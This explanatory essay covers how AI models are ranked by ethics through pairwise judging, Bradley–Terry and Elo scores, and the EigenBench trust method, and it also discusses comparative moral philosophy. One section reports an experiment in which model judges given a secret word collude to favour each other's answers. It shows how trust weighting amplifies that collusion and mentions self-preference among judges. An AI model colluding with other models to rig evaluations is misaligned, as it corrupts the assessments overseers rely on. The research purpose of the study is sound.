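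Judges also need an option to say that neither answer is more ethical. Suppose 100 judges read two replies, and 20 prefer A's, 20 prefer B's and 60 see no moral difference. With a tie option, A and B draw. Without one, the 60 have to choose on some other ground, and if 40 of them pick A's because it reads more smoothly, A wins 60 to 40. Aharoni and colleagues offered "no preference", but Meincke and colleagues asked people to choose one piece of advice, so some of GPT-4's 53.7 per cent may have come from people who thought the two equally useful.

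Researchers should either state the standard they want judges to apply or deliberately leave it open. On Aharoni's ten questions, GPT-4 had a clear lead on intelligence but none on compassion, which shows how much the wording matters. A stated standard, such as "which reply does more to protect the people affected?", makes the result easier to interpret but builds in the researchers' own view of what matters. If the question is just "which is more ethical?", judges use their own standards, and two who choose the same reply may have opposite reasons. An open question is reasonable for finding out what a population thinks, but researchers shouldn't then present the answer as a score on any particular moral theory.

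Who the judges are also matters. In the pilot by Meincke and colleagues, laypeople chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 59.6 per cent of the time and MBA students 51.3 per cent. Academics and clergy chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 of them made the comparison, so that figure is very uncertain. Researchers who claim that "people" find a model more ethical should name the population and explain how they recruited from it. They should do the same for the human competitor, since beating the best of 68 students is different from beating a professional ethicist or an average adult.

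A study needs enough cases as well as enough judges. Meincke and colleagues found four dilemmas in which people were less inclined to choose GPT-4 after reading its advice. These tended to be less emotional problems, such as whether to move unattended beach gear, where Appiah gave clear instructions and GPT-4 was more abstract. A different selection of dilemmas could therefore have changed the overall result. Aharoni and colleagues had 286 judges but only ten cases, each with one answer from GPT-4 and one to compare it with. Another thousand judges would make the result for those twenty answers more precise, but wouldn't show whether GPT-4 would also win on other cases.

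## How are many pairwise judgements turned into a ranking?

If only two models compete, the one with more wins ranks first. With eight models there are 28 possible pairs, and a model may win often because it faced weak opponents. Researchers therefore usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each one's strength from all the comparisons at once. When language models judge the comparisons, researchers also have to decide how much to trust each judge.

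### Bradley–Terry strengths and Elo points

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a positive number called its strength. If A's strength is *a* and B's is *b*, the chance that a judge prefers A is *a* / (*a* + *b*). If judges prefer A in 60 of 100 comparisons with B, the odds in A's favour are 60 to 40, so the best estimate is that A is 1.5 times as strong as B.

Many leaderboards convert strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The gap between two competitors is 400 × log₁₀(*a*/*b*) points, or about 70 here. With only 100 independent comparisons, the 95 per cent interval for A's win rate runs from about 50 to 70 per cent, which corresponds to a gap of about 3 to 144 points.

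The model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If judges also prefer B to C 60 per cent of the time, A is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as strong as C, so judges should prefer A to C about 69 per cent of the time.

The predictions depend only on the ratios between strengths, so doubling every strength leaves them the same. The usual average of 1500 points is therefore a convention, and a score of 1570 doesn't mean that a model has met any particular moral standard.

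The basic formula doesn't account for ties. In the earlier invented comparison over 200 cases, judges preferred A's reply in 120, B's in 60 and neither in 20. If the researcher drops the ties, the odds in A's favour are 2 to 1 and the gap is 120 points. If she counts each tie as half a win for each model, the gap is 108 points. The Bradley–Terry–Davidson model instead treats a tie as a separate outcome and estimates how readily judges declare one.

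### Cycles

The prediction about A and C assumes that preferences form a single order, which they may not. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each in 60 comparisons out of 100. Every model then has 100 wins and 100 losses. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means finding strengths that predict each competitor's actual number of wins, and equal strengths do this exactly (50 + 50 = 100). All three models therefore score 1500, as they would if judges had split evenly on every pair, so the scores don't show that judges had a preference in each pair.

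A cycle can arise even when every judge is consistent. Suppose one judge cares most about honesty and ranks the models A, B, C. Another cares most about kindness and ranks them B, C, A, and a third cares most about fairness and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

A single judge's preferences can also form a loop, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a *cycle rate*, the share of all groups of three items in which a judge's preferences form a loop. A judge that chose at random would produce a loop in a quarter of the groups, because 2 of the 8 possible patterns are loops.

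Cycles distort the ranking more when researchers save money by comparing every model with one fixed baseline. In the 60 per cent example, the choice of baseline determines which model comes first.

| Baseline | Win rates against the baseline | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 60%, B 40% | C, A, B |
| B | A 60%, C 40% | A, B, C |
| C | B 60%, A 40% | B, C, A |

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) traces such cycles partly to judges favouring answers because of their position and partly to the judges' own reasoning. It proposes comparing every model with every other in a round-robin tournament, then fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results. This makes rankings more robust, but models in a perfect cycle still come out tied.

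### How EigenBench works

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate version of this approach to rank models by how well they fit a value system. The models themselves are the judges, and there are no reference labels. Unless otherwise noted, the results below come from the latest version of the paper, presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

The researchers begin with a constitution. The Universal Kindness constitution has eight criteria, such as preferring the response that "considers impacts on all potentially affected parties". Two other constitutions cover Conservatism and Deep Ecology, a philosophy that values all living things for their own sake. The scenarios are mostly questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as "What's the purpose of life?"

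Two models answer the same scenario without being shown the constitution or told that they will be judged. A judge model reads the constitution and writes a reflection on how well each answer fits it. It then reads both answers with its reflections and chooses one answer or declares a tie. The judge isn't told which models wrote the answers.

One scenario in the conference slides by Chang and colleagues is the question of how humans will become extinct. Claude 4 Sonnet, the judge, preferred Grok 4's casual answer to DeepSeek v3's, which it thought contained cynical mockery of humanity. Claude was comparing the two models' attitudes, since neither answer involved a moral decision. EigenBench scores based on such questions are better evidence of how a model converses than of what it would do in a moral dilemma.

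EigenBench also shows the judge each pair in reverse order, and records a tie if the judge favours the same position both times. Qian and colleagues instead average the judge's probabilities across the two orders. If a judge gives A an 80 per cent chance of being better when A comes first, and B a 60 per cent chance when B comes first, A's average is (80 + 40)/2 = 60 per cent. This keeps a mild preference for A that EigenBench would record as a tie.

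The researchers then fit a Bradley–Terry–Davidson model. Because judges may interpret kindness differently, each competitor can have several scores, and each judge has its own weights for them. Suppose there are two scores. The fitting procedure produces them without labels, but we might think of them as warmth and honesty. Competitor A scores 1 on warmth and 0 on honesty, and competitor B scores the reverse. For a judge that gives warmth a weight of 1 and honesty a weight of 0, A's strength is e¹ ≈ 2.72 and B's is e⁰ = 1. The value for a tie is √(2.72 × 1) ≈ 1.65, multiplied by a number for how readily this judge calls ties. If that number is 1, A wins about half the time, ties about three times in ten and loses about one time in five. A judge that gives weight only to honesty prefers B instead.

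The researchers use the fitted strengths to calculate the probability that each judge would pick each model's answer as the best of the group. For each judge, these probabilities add up to 1 and serve as the judge's trust in each model. Here is an invented example with three models.

| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
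| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

An algorithm called EigenTrust turns this table into one score per model, weighting each judge's judgements by the judge's own score. Because the weights depend on the scores, the calculation can start with equal weights and repeat until the scores stop changing. In the first round, A's score is the average of its column, 0.4. In the second, it is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.333 × 0.4 + 0.267 × 0.3 = 0.413.

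| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 0.413 | 0.333 | 0.253 |
| 3 | 0.416 | 0.333 | 0.251 |
| Stable | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.250 |

Chang and colleagues suggest imagining that the judges take turns, and that the next judge is the model whose answer the current judge rates highest. A's stable score means that A would be the judge 41.7 per cent of the time.

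EigenBench converts each score to Elo points by multiplying it by the number of models, taking the logarithm to base 10, multiplying by 400 and adding 1500. This gives 1539 for A, 1500 for B and 1450 for C. With equal weights, they would have been 1532, 1500 and 1461. A gap in these points represents a ratio of trust, not a head-to-head win rate, so the 89 points between A and C mean that A has 1.67 times as much trust as C.

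### Results by constitution

The table gives each model's score, followed in brackets by its average rating of itself, out of seven, on the same criteria.

| Model | Universal Kindness | Conservatism | Deep Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1551 (7.00) | 1505 (5.80) | 1530 (5.25) |
| Qwen 3 | 1538 (7.00) | 1452 (6.30) | 1526 (6.58) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 (6.13) | 1520 (4.80) | 1482 (5.25) |
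| Kimi K2 | 1493 (6.88) | 1439 (6.60) | 1603 (7.00) |
| GPT 4.1 | 1489 (6.50) | 1505 (6.60) | 1450 (6.67) |
| Grok 4 | 1484 (7.00) | 1529 (6.67) | 1426 (6.33) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1447 (6.25) | 1516 (6.00) | 1435 (6.67) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1435 (6.50) | 1514 (6.10) | 1472 (6.17) |

Kimi K2 is first on Deep Ecology and last on Conservatism, while Grok 4 is the reverse. The rankings would probably not change this much if the judges ignored the constitution and simply rewarded good writing, so the judges seem to be applying the criteria. The results also give no basis for calling either model more ethical overall. Even on a single constitution, some differences are small. Six models are within 24 points of each other on Conservatism, so the highest of them has only about 15 per cent more trust than the lowest.

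Models' self-ratings don't reliably predict these scores. The rank correlation between the two is roughly 0.4 for Universal Kindness, −0.2 for Conservatism and 0 for Deep Ecology, where 1 means they put the models in the same order and about 0 means they are unrelated. With eight models, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero. Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating on kindness, but the judges ranked it third. The mismatch may arise because models report their own behaviour inaccurately, or because some give themselves lower ratings than others for similar behaviour.

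In the first version of EigenBench, the self-ratings for conservatism ranked five models in exactly the opposite order to the judges, but this is no longer the case. Grok 4 had the highest self-rating and the lowest score (1459) in the first version, and now has the highest of both. Between the versions, the number of criteria for conservatism fell from eleven to ten, and the number of models rose by three. Either change could have contributed, so it would be unwise to judge from one run which model is the most conservative.

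Only the first version reports a test in which Chang and colleagues had two Claude models and two GPT models judge each other by principles from Claude's constitution and from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Claude 4 Sonnet came first on both, with 1532 and 1563 points. Four models are too few to support general conclusions about the two companies' models, but the result suggests that a developer's model won't necessarily come first on the developer's own document.

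Instructions can change a model's score more than switching to a different model does. Chang and colleagues gave five models five personas each (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and scored all 25 combinations on Universal Kindness. Differences between models, averaged over their personas, account for 21 per cent of the variance in trust scores, and differences between the personas of a single model account for 79 per cent. The 79 per cent also includes noise and any tendency of a persona to affect some models more than others. Chang and colleagues take the 21 per cent as evidence that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. That seems reasonable, but a company that adds its own instructions to a model can't assume the model will keep the rank it had with the neutral persona.

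### Changing the scenarios or the group of models

The first version reports Universal Kindness scores on three sets of scenarios. Open Assistant contains opening messages from people's conversations with language models, including "Hello, could you introduce yourself?" AIRiskDilemmas contains moral dilemmas that a model wrote about AI systems, such as whether to expose another AI that misreports its efficiency if exposing it could cause power cuts.

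| Scenarios | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT 4.1 | Grok 4 | DeepSeek v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AskReddit | 1567 | 1530 | 1478 | 1468 | 1419 |
| AIRiskDilemmas | 1543 | 1538 | 1433 | 1493 | 1468 |
| Open Assistant | 1568 | 1460 | 1403 | 1559 | 1448 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first on every dataset, but Grok 4 scores 91 points higher on Open Assistant than on AskReddit, and Claude 4 Sonnet scores 70 points lower. GPT 4.1 ranks third on AskReddit and last on the dilemmas. The dilemmas are the only set whose prompts consistently require moral decisions, so their scores deserve more weight than the AskReddit scores for someone who wants to know how models make such decisions.

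Changing the group of models had a smaller effect. Also in the first version, the researchers added two models to the original four and rescaled the results to compare those four. The largest change was a 23-point fall for Grok 4.

More comparisons reduce random error, but slowly. In a run with 37 models and 140,000 comparisons, the difference between scores from two separate samples shrank roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error would take about four times as many comparisons. They don't reduce other errors. A larger sample of AskReddit questions would still provide little evidence about moral dilemmas.

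### Order bias and colluding judges

Chang and colleagues also tested five small models as judges, with and without the step of first reflecting on each answer separately. Contradictions in the table are pairs where the judge favoured the same position in both orders. A judge that chose at random would contradict itself in half the pairs and produce a cycle in a quarter of the groups of three.

| Judge | Contradictions, without reflection | Contradictions, with reflection | Cycles, without reflection | Cycles, with reflection |
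|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42% | 28% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT 4o Mini | 27% | 15% | 7% | 3% |
| GPT 4.1 Nano | 45% | 27% | 15% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 19% | 7% | 3% |

Reflection helped every judge, but about a fifth of the pairs still produced contradictions. Claude 3 Haiku mostly favoured the second answer, while GPT 4.1 Nano mostly favoured the first. Counting contradictions as ties stops either bias from favouring a particular model, but loses some information. The models that produced the main rankings are larger and may be less biased, but these figures don't cover them.

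Judges could also try to rig the result. To test this, the researchers gave some copies of GPT 4.1 Mini a secret word, "plebeian", and told them to use it in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. They added as many as five of these colluders to a group of three ordinary personas. The colluders' scores rose quickly as more were added.

Chang and colleagues report that the scores of the three ordinary personas were relatively unaffected. But the team rescaled those three scores as a group, so this only means that the personas kept their positions relative to each other. The colluders also sometimes disobeyed their instructions, and the researchers expect that a more forceful prompt would let colluders dominate the ranking once they were a majority.

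Weighting judges by the trust they receive can make collusion more effective. Suppose ordinary judges give the colluders 20 per cent of their trust, and the colluders give each other 95 per cent of theirs. If the colluders' total share of trust is *c*, the stable result satisfies *c* = 0.2 × (1 − *c*) + 0.95 × *c*, so *c* is 80 per cent. If half the judges were colluders and every judge had equal weight, the colluders would get 57.5 per cent.

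This can happen without a deliberate plot. Qian and colleagues list self-preference among the known biases of model judges, along with a preference for longer answers and sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. EigenBench's published procedure picks each judge at random from the whole group, so a model may judge its own answers. Models with similar training might also recognise and favour each other's style, even though the answers are anonymous.

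One safeguard, which Chang and colleagues tried with two human judges, is to give people a fixed share of the influence. If people had 30 per cent of the influence in the example and gave the colluders 20 per cent of their trust, the colluders' share would fall from 80 to about 42 per cent.

### Comparison with seven people

Chang and colleagues also asked seven people, including some of the paper's authors, to judge the eight models' answers by the kindness criteria. Each person covered about 50 scenarios. The team estimated each person's trust in the eight models and measured the distance between any two judges by adding up the absolute differences between their trust values. For example, with three models, the distance between trust of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2.

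The average distance was 0.3133 between people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. The researchers conclude that models approximate human judgements about as closely as people approximate each other. But their average for people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Without those seven zeros, the average distance between two different people is 0.3133 × 49/42, or about 0.37. Models were therefore closer to people, on average, than people were to each other.

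A judge with no opinions could get a similarly good result. If one person's trust in three models is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and another's is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the distance between them is 0.6. A judge that trusts all three models equally is only 0.33 from each person, because it sits between them. Noise could have the same effect, since each person judged few scenarios and random error in both people's estimates pushes them apart.

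The seven people differed considerably in what they responded to, and they called ties much more often than the models did. If people often find two answers equally kind when a model does not, the model's ranking may be more decisive than theirs would be. A better test would include more people, none of them authors, and measure how often people and models choose the same answer from each pair.

### Are better-behaved models better judges?

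EigenBench gives high-scoring models more influence, based on the premise that "kinder models are also better judges of kindness", as the conference slides summarise it. This is plausible to the extent that being kind and judging kindness need the same understanding. A model that doesn't notice that a remark is hurtful may make such remarks and fail to penalise them in others.

But a model can recognise a value without acting on it, just as a successful con artist needs a good sense of what honesty looks like. A model with the corporate persona might write brisk answers and still pick out the kinder of two replies, and a model that isn't conservative could apply a list of conservative criteria accurately. A very kind model might even judge less well if it were reluctant to find fault.

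The premise matters only when judges disagree, because if they all had the same row of trust values, weighting the judges differently would change nothing. When they disagree, the premise can determine which model ranks first, as in this invented example.

| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.367 | 0.433 | 0.200 |
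| Score with EigenTrust weights | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.173 |

B leads if every judge counts equally, but A leads under EigenTrust because C, which strongly prefers B, has little influence. This corrects a mistake if C is a poor judge and introduces one if C is unkind but judges well. We can't tell which from the trust values, so testing the premise requires an independent measure of good judging.

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) is the closest test so far, though it concerns helpfulness. It ranked 15 models by how well they answered users' requests and again by how well they judged other models' answers, with GPT-4o as the standard for both. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 on a set of difficult, mostly technical requests, 0.84 on a more open-ended set and 0.94 on a mixed set.

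These correlations are high, but GPT-4o's role may have inflated them. A model with preferences similar to GPT-4o's will write answers that GPT-4o rates highly and also agree with its judgements, whether or not those preferences are good. The researchers also discarded every pair on which GPT-4o gave inconsistent judgements when the order changed (58 per cent of the open-ended pairs and 51 per cent of the technical ones). Without this filter, the correlations dropped considerably.

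Human votes also give the premise some support. A benchmark that scores models only as judges, combined with a test of following instructions, had a correlation of 0.94 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The premise therefore seems sound for general helpfulness, where a more capable model is likely to be better at both answering and judging. EigenBench did fairly well on science questions with known answers, perhaps for the same reason. Kindness may depend less on capability, and neither result shows that kinder models are better at judging kindness.

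### Estimating each judge's reliability

Researchers can avoid the premise by estimating a judge's reliability from its judgements instead of its conduct. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds one number per judge, γ (gamma), to the Bradley–Terry model. The odds that a judge prefers A to B are the ratio of their strengths raised to the power γ. If A is 1.5 times as strong as B, a judge with γ = 1 prefers A 60 per cent of the time. A sharper judge with γ = 3 has odds of 1.5³ ≈ 3.4, so it prefers A 77 per cent of the time. A judge with γ = 0.2 prefers A only 52 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing.

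The ordinary Bradley–Terry model can't describe a mixture of such judges accurately. Suppose the judges with γ = 3 and γ = 0.2 make equally many comparisons, and that A is 1.5 times as strong as B, and B 1.5 times as strong as C. Together the judges prefer A to B about 65 per cent of the time, and B to C equally often. From these rates, the ordinary model predicts that they will prefer A to C 77 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is 73 per cent. The ordinary model still ranks A, B and C correctly in this balanced example, but its estimates of the gaps between them are wrong.

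More data doesn't remove this kind of error. Xu and colleagues warn that more data can make a ranking "more confidently wrong", because the interval around a biased estimate keeps shrinking. In their simulations, 95 per cent intervals from the ordinary model contained the true score less often as the number of comparisons grew, while those from the model with γ contained it about 95 per cent of the time throughout.

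The same thing happens with any bias that all the judges share. Suppose two models are equally ethical, but the judges' preference for long answers gives one of them a 53 per cent win rate. After 100 comparisons, the interval runs from about 43 to 63 per cent, so a careful researcher wouldn't claim a difference. After 10,000, it runs from 52 to 54 per cent, and the difference looks established.

On Chatbot Arena data, with ten models as judges, estimating the judges' reliability raised the ranking's correlation with one based on human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first. Xu and colleagues call this a correction, but GPT-4 was effectively tied with the runner-up, since their scores were 0.728 and 0.725 and the intervals around them overlap almost completely.

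Qian and colleagues developed a similar method that also takes into account each judge's confidence in its choices. In tests on generated text, such as news summaries, it consistently did better than averaging the judges' opinions. The judges it rated as more reliable tended to have fewer cycles. Neither team tested its method on moral judgements.

Both methods identify judges with clear preferences that fit the overall ranking. This helps detect judges that guess, but not judges that are consistently wrong. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would never contradict itself when the two answers were swapped, and would never produce a cycle, because length puts answers in a single order. If most of the judges did this, the methods would rate them as reliable and give less weight to a judge that based its choices on ethics.

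Two recent findings suggest this is a practical concern. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small open models as judges. The models gave exactly the same judgement on repeat trials 97.3 and 92.3 per cent of the time, but this repeatability was distinct from agreement with human ratings. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between model judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment.

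Xu and colleagues prove that the comparisons alone can't determine the direction of the scale. If we reversed the ranking and also assumed that every judge prefers the worse answer, the predicted probabilities would be the same. They rule this out by requiring γ to be positive, which means assuming that each judge is at least slightly more likely to prefer the better answer. That is usually a safe assumption about summaries of news articles, but it needs a separate argument for moral questions.

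## Does "more ethical than" need a ground truth of its own?

Xu and colleagues could determine which end of their scale was better only by assuming that every judge tends to favour the better answer. On a moral question, that assumption makes sense only if one answer is better. A researcher who ranks models directly doesn't have to write an answer key, but she may still depend on moral facts if she wants to say that the top model is more ethical, and not only that judges preferred it.

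### The case that it does

LaCroix and Luccioni treat ranking as a by-product of scoring, so their argument works best against rankings derived from scores. If the metric doesn't measure anything moral, the difference between two scores doesn't either. Rankings made by direct comparison don't start from scores, so the argument needs another step to apply to them.

"More ethical than" may need a ground truth because judges can get a comparison wrong. Suppose most of the judges share a prejudice against Roma people and prefer the model whose advice reflects it. Most of us would say that they got the comparison wrong, but they can only be wrong if something other than their own preferences makes one model more ethical than the other. If the researcher accepts that something does, she relies on a truth about the comparison that isn't in her data. If she denies it, "more ethical" just means "preferred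 by these judges", and her study is a survey of their preferences.

People who reject moral facts have no reason to make an exception for comparisons. A non-cognitivist will take "A is more ethical than B" to express a preference for A's conduct, not to state a fact. An error theorist thinks that nothing has any moral quality, so no model can have more of it than another. A judge who accepted error theory and wanted to say only true things could never call one model more ethical than another. She couldn't call them tied either, since a tie normally means that the two have equal moral merit.

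A comparison depends on moral truth as much as an absolute claim does, but making one may require less moral knowledge. A judge can see that A's reply is better than B's without knowing the best possible reply or where the line between right and wrong falls.

### Comparing without knowing the ideal

In *The Idea of Justice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2008) complains that political philosophers have mostly tried to describe a perfectly just society, which doesn't tell us how to compare two imperfect ones. He compares the United States when more than 40 million people there had no medical insurance with the same country after that one problem is solved. Neither is perfectly just, so a theory that only sorts societies into "just" and "not just" classes both as "not just", although the second is clearly better.

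Sen thinks such comparisons don't need the ideal either. Someone can argue for a Picasso over a Dalí without first identifying the perfect picture. And knowing that Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help decide whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley.

If Sen is right, people can agree on a comparison while disagreeing about the ideal. Take the woman who has promised to help a friend move house and whose sister then falls ill. Suppose three people rank three possible replies to her:

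- P: keep the promise, and find a neighbour to look after the children
- Q: go to the sister, and ring the friend tonight
- R: go to the sister, and tell the friend nothing

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | P | Q | R |
| Person 2 | Q | P | R |
| Person 3 | Q | R | P |

They disagree about the best reply, but all three prefer Q to R. If model A gives Q and model B gives R, all three will agree that A did better. An accuracy test would give both models the same score, because both send her to the sister.

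The three people's shared views form what Sen calls a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others open. He thinks such an ordering is often enough to act on. But a researcher who requires unanimity may have to leave many pairs unranked. If each of five judges independently has a 90 per cent chance of preferring the better of two replies, they will be unanimous on only about 59 per cent of pairs (0.9⁵).

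Sen also denies that an ideal would settle the comparisons if we had one. Societies can fall short of perfect justice in different ways, for example by restricting liberty or by distributing wealth unfairly, and a description of the ideal doesn't include a way of weighing one failure against another. Similarly, an answer key describes a model that makes no mistakes, but it doesn't determine which of two models with different mistakes is further from that ideal. Counting the mistakes, as accuracy does, is only one way to compare the models.

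The Crooked Timber blog post *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) replies that making societies more just involves more than comparing them. It argues that we also have to weigh principles of justice against each other and decide whether one generation may be sacrificed for the next, and that this requires a theory of perfect justice. That may be true of some trade-offs, but it is hard to see why everyone who prefers Q to R would need such a theory.

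The philosopher A. John Simmons (2010), in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, raises a different objection, that a local improvement may lead away from the goal. He adapts the comparison with mountains. If we want to reach the highest peak, we shouldn't always choose the higher of two lesser peaks on the way, because the other may be on a better route. To plan the route, we have to know which peak we are heading for.

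Suppose a developer trains a model by keeping whichever version judges find more ethical. Version 1 gives poor advice on hard moral questions, and version 2 declines to answer them. Judges may reasonably find version 2 more ethical because it does less harm. But if the developer wants a model that helps people think through such questions, version 2 may be a step in the wrong direction, since it no longer gives any advice to correct. After many such comparisons, the developer could end up with a model that is very good at declining but doesn't help with these questions.

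Simmons's point is about which changes to pursue. It doesn't show that the judges were mistaken about the two versions, and a hospital choosing between two finished models can ignore it. A developer does have to consider it, but she may need only a rough idea of the goal, such as "a model that gives good advice on hard questions", rather than a complete answer key.

### Better and worse without right and wrong

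Some utilitarians think morality is fundamentally comparative. In *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, Alastair Norcross (2006) proposes that, at the fundamental level, acts are only better or worse than the available alternatives, by a larger or smaller amount, and never right or wrong.

Norcross's main example is charity. Suppose people are obliged to give 10 per cent of their income. Smith is wavering between giving 9 and 10 per cent, and Jones between 11 and 12, and in each case the difference is $5,000. The extra money does as much good from either of them, so a utilitarian should care equally about persuading each. But if there were an important line between right and wrong at 10 per cent, persuading Smith should matter more. Norcross concludes that a utilitarian has no reason to care about the line. Morality can still guide people without it, because if one act is better than another,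 that is a reason to prefer it, and the reason is stronger when the difference is larger.

On this view, an all-or-nothing label loses most of the moral information. If the label is "give 10 per cent", a model that recommends 9 per cent and a model that recommends nothing both score zero, though a judge comparing the two replies would easily see the difference.

Norcross gets rid of the threshold but still relies on moral facts about which outcomes are better and by how much. His view therefore requires more than a label of "right" or "wrong" does, and an error theorist would reject it just as firmly. He also addresses only people who are already drawn to judging acts by their consequences. For someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself, whether a model lied is usually a yes-or-no question.

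Norcross (1997), in *Good and bad actions*, argues that a consequentialist can't, strictly speaking, call an act better or worse than an act by a different person or at a different time, but only better or worse than its own possible alternatives. On this view, it makes no sense to compare what model A did in one hospital with what model B did in another. But if both models answer the same question from the same patient, we can treat their replies as two options for a single decision and ask which is better. This is another reason to give both models identical cases.

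Lawlor (2009), in *The Rejection of Scalar Consequentialism*, replies that there is nothing wrong with deriving absolutes such as "right" from something that comes in degrees, and that Norcross can't justify his claim that every threshold is arbitrary. A hospital's pass mark supports Lawlor up to a point. The hospital might require a model to make serious errors no more often than the staff who now give the advice. People could debate the exact figure, but it wouldn't be arbitrary.

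David Estlund points out in *Just and Juster* (2016) that if we could only judge one thing juster than another, we couldn't say that slavery is unjust, or that it is gravely unjust. We couldn't even say that it is *much* more unjust than unequal pay. For that we need an interval scale, which lets us compare the gaps between positions as well as their order.

The Elo gap between two models measures how reliably judges prefer one to the other, which can differ greatly from how much more ethical its conduct is. A large gap therefore doesn't show that one model is much more ethical, and a gap of 100 points need not mean twice the ethical difference of a gap of 50. Suppose model A's replies are always very slightly kinder than model B's, and judges notice this 99 times in 100. A's lead will be about 800 points. If model C's advice is far more ethical than model D's, but the reasons are subtle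 and only 60 judges in 100 see them, C's lead will be about 70 points.

Estlund grants, for the sake of argument, that comparisons are enough for choosing between options, but he objects that we often reach those comparisons through absolute judgements. A judge who marks down a reply for telling the woman to leave two small children alone all day probably does so out of a belief that leaving them would be wrong. EigenBench builds this step in by having judges reflect on each answer separately. Judges who rank answers directly may also be applying labels such as "wrong" without recording them.

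### When neither option is better

We usually assume that if two things can be compared, one is better or they are equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that there is a fourth possibility, which she calls being *on a par*. One of her examples is a choice between careers:

1. A particular career in law is neither better nor worse than a particular career in philosophy.
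2. The same legal career with an extra $1,000 in salary is better than the original.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the career in philosophy.

If the two original careers had been exactly equal, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other. So they weren't equal, although neither was better.

Many philosophers would conclude that the careers can't be compared at all. Ruth Chang argues against this kind of conclusion by considering whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She imagines a long line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. If one small change can't make a comparable pair incomparable, then Mozart is also comparable to every sculptor back up the line, including Michelangelo.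 In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) suspects that this argument has the same flaw as the argument that a single grain must be a heap because removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap.

Others think that one option in a hard case is better but we can't tell which, or that "better" is too vague to settle the matter. Whichever view is right, judges who can't rank two replies don't necessarily consider them equally good.

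Moral considerations can conflict in this way. Ruth Chang gives the example of the duty to keep promises and the requirement not to cause unnecessary pain. Suppose reply A is honest but blunt, reply B is gentle but leaves something out, and reply A+ is A with a sentence of apology added. In 100 comparisons of each pair, judges prefer A+ to A 90 times, but they call every comparison with B a tie. The table shows the predictions of a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these results, with each tie counted as half a win.

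| Comparison | Judges | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A+ against A | 90% for A+ | 76% for A+ |
| A+ against B | 50% for A+ | 64% for A+ |
| B against A | 50% for B | 64% for B |

The fitted scores put B 100 Elo points below A+ and 100 points above A. A leaderboard would therefore rank them A+, B, A, although no judge ever preferred B to A or A+ to B. The method gives each reply a single number, so it can't record that B is level with two replies that aren't level with each other. This problem arises because parity, unlike equality and betterness, isn't transitive, as Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) point out. They expect this to be a considerable extra challenge for robots that have to make decisions.

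Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026) describes forcing a ranking on options that are on a par as a distortion of values. Chang wants designers to build AI systems that recognise hard choices and leave them to people. Researchers who rank models could test whether tied replies are on a par by slightly improving one and asking the judges to compare them again. If the tie breaks, the replies were probably close to equal. If the tie remains, they may be on a par, provided the judges also prefer the improved reply to its original version, which would show that they noticed the change.

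### Ten dilemmas, one of them grave

Even if every case has a clear answer, somebody has to decide how to combine the cases. Suppose two models face ten dilemmas, one with a life at stake and nine that are minor. Model A gets the nine minor cases right but fails the grave one. Model B gets the grave case right but fails three of the minor ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Grave case | Wrong | Right |
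| Minor cases | 9 of 9 right | 6 of 9 right |
| Score if every case counts 1 | 9/10 = 90% | 7/10 = 70% |
| Score if the grave case counts 20 | 9/29 = 31% | 26/29 = 90% |

Choosing a weight of 20 is a moral judgement, and so is choosing a weight of 1, which treats a death as no more important than a tactless reply to a wedding invitation. Using plain accuracy implicitly sets the weight to 1.

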